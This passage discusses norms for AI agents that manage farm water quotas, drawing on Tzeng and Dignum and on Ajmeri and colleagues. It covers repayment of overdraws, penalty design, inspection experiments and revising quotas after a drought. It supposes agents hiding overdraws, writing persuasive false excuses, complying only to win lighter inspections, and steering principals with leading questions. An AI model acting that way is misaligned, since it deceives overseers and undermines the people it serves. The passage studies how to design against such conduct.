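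Tzeng and Dignum suggest judging conduct over a longer period. In their example, someone who cares about the environment drives to work in severe weather, then makes up for it by not using the car for a weekend trip. Similarly, an agent that takes 3 extra units of water to fight a fire could draw 17 instead of 20 the next season. But they admit it is unclear when a temporary departure has become permanent. A farm that borrowed water every summer without repaying it would in effect have a larger quota, so the district would need a deadline for repayment. Repayment also comes too late for a neighbour whose crop needed the water in August.

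The penalties have to make honest reporting worthwhile. Suppose an agent that hides an overdraw has a one-in-five chance of a fine of 20, which costs it 4 on average. If it reports the overdraw and the district rejects its reason, it pays the full 20. On fines alone, reporting is cheaper only if the agent is more than 80% sure that the district will accept its reason. Having to repay the water makes reporting even less attractive. The district could set a lower fine for violations that agents report themselves, but if the fine were too low, agents would treat it as the price of extra water.

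The district also shouldn't rely on an agent's explanation alone, since a language model can write a convincing excuse for almost anything. A call to the fire brigade would be better evidence. If many farms make the same well-supported excuse, the district should probably write an exception into the quota.

### Telling conviction from fear

To save money on inspections, the district needs to know how many farms would comply without them. A single farm's record can't show this, but the reservoir's water level might show it for the whole group.

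Suppose 50 farms may each draw 20 units of water a month, and under normal inspections their total stays within the permitted 1,000. The district then announces fewer inspections for a month. If the reservoir loses 1,060 units, after allowing for evaporation and leaks, fear of inspections had probably been preventing some overdrawing, though the district still wouldn't know which farms were responsible. If the total stayed at 1,000, some agents might have complied only to make the lighter inspections permanent. Because the experiment could deplete the reservoir, a wet month would be the safest time to try it, although farms have the least reason to cheat then.

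### Revising the quota after a drought

Ajmeri and colleagues point out that surroundings, norms and values change at different speeds. People stop trusting norms that change too slowly, but they can't coordinate if norms change too quickly. A farmer who plants trees, for example, needs to know roughly how much water she will have in the coming years. It can be hard to tell when a norm should change, because a dry summer may be bad luck or the beginning of a drier climate.

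If one season in five is normally dry, the chance of two dry seasons in a row is 4%, and the chance of three is 0.8%. Three would be stronger evidence that the climate had changed, but under the fixed rule two are enough to empty the reservoir. The district can avoid this dilemma by deciding in advance how the quota will respond to the weather. The combined rule halves every farm's share in a dry season, so nobody has to revise the rule. The farmers would have to agree on what counts as dry and who reads the rain gauge, which is easier before a drought than during one.

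The farmers would still need to revise the rule if droughts became more frequent than planned, or if their values changed. Ajmeri and colleagues want a process in which the organisation identifies the norm at fault, explores alternatives and lets members deliberate before it adopts one. They also mention suspending a norm temporarily, which could prevent mass violations while the farmers negotiate.

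Farmers may also need to reconsider what they want. Ajmeri and colleagues propose agents that notice when they repeatedly can't satisfy both the norm and their principal's values, then ask the principal about the conflict. If no plan had met both the quota and a farmer's harvest target for three seasons, her agent might ask whether she still ranked income above reserves. If it didn't ask, it could leave her in a trust trap, relying on advice that fits her old values but not the drier climate. But leading questions could push her towards whatever the agent's maker or the district preferred.

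Ajmeri and colleagues see risks in relying on either process alone. An organisation that always adjusts its norms to its members may give in to passing demands. If members never reconsider their values, the organisation may have to adopt ever more rigid or complicated rules. The district also has more power than any one farmer, and it could blame every conflict on the farmer's values to avoid changing a bad quota. People should therefore be able to inspect the questions an agent asks its principal, and the principal should make the final decision about what she values.
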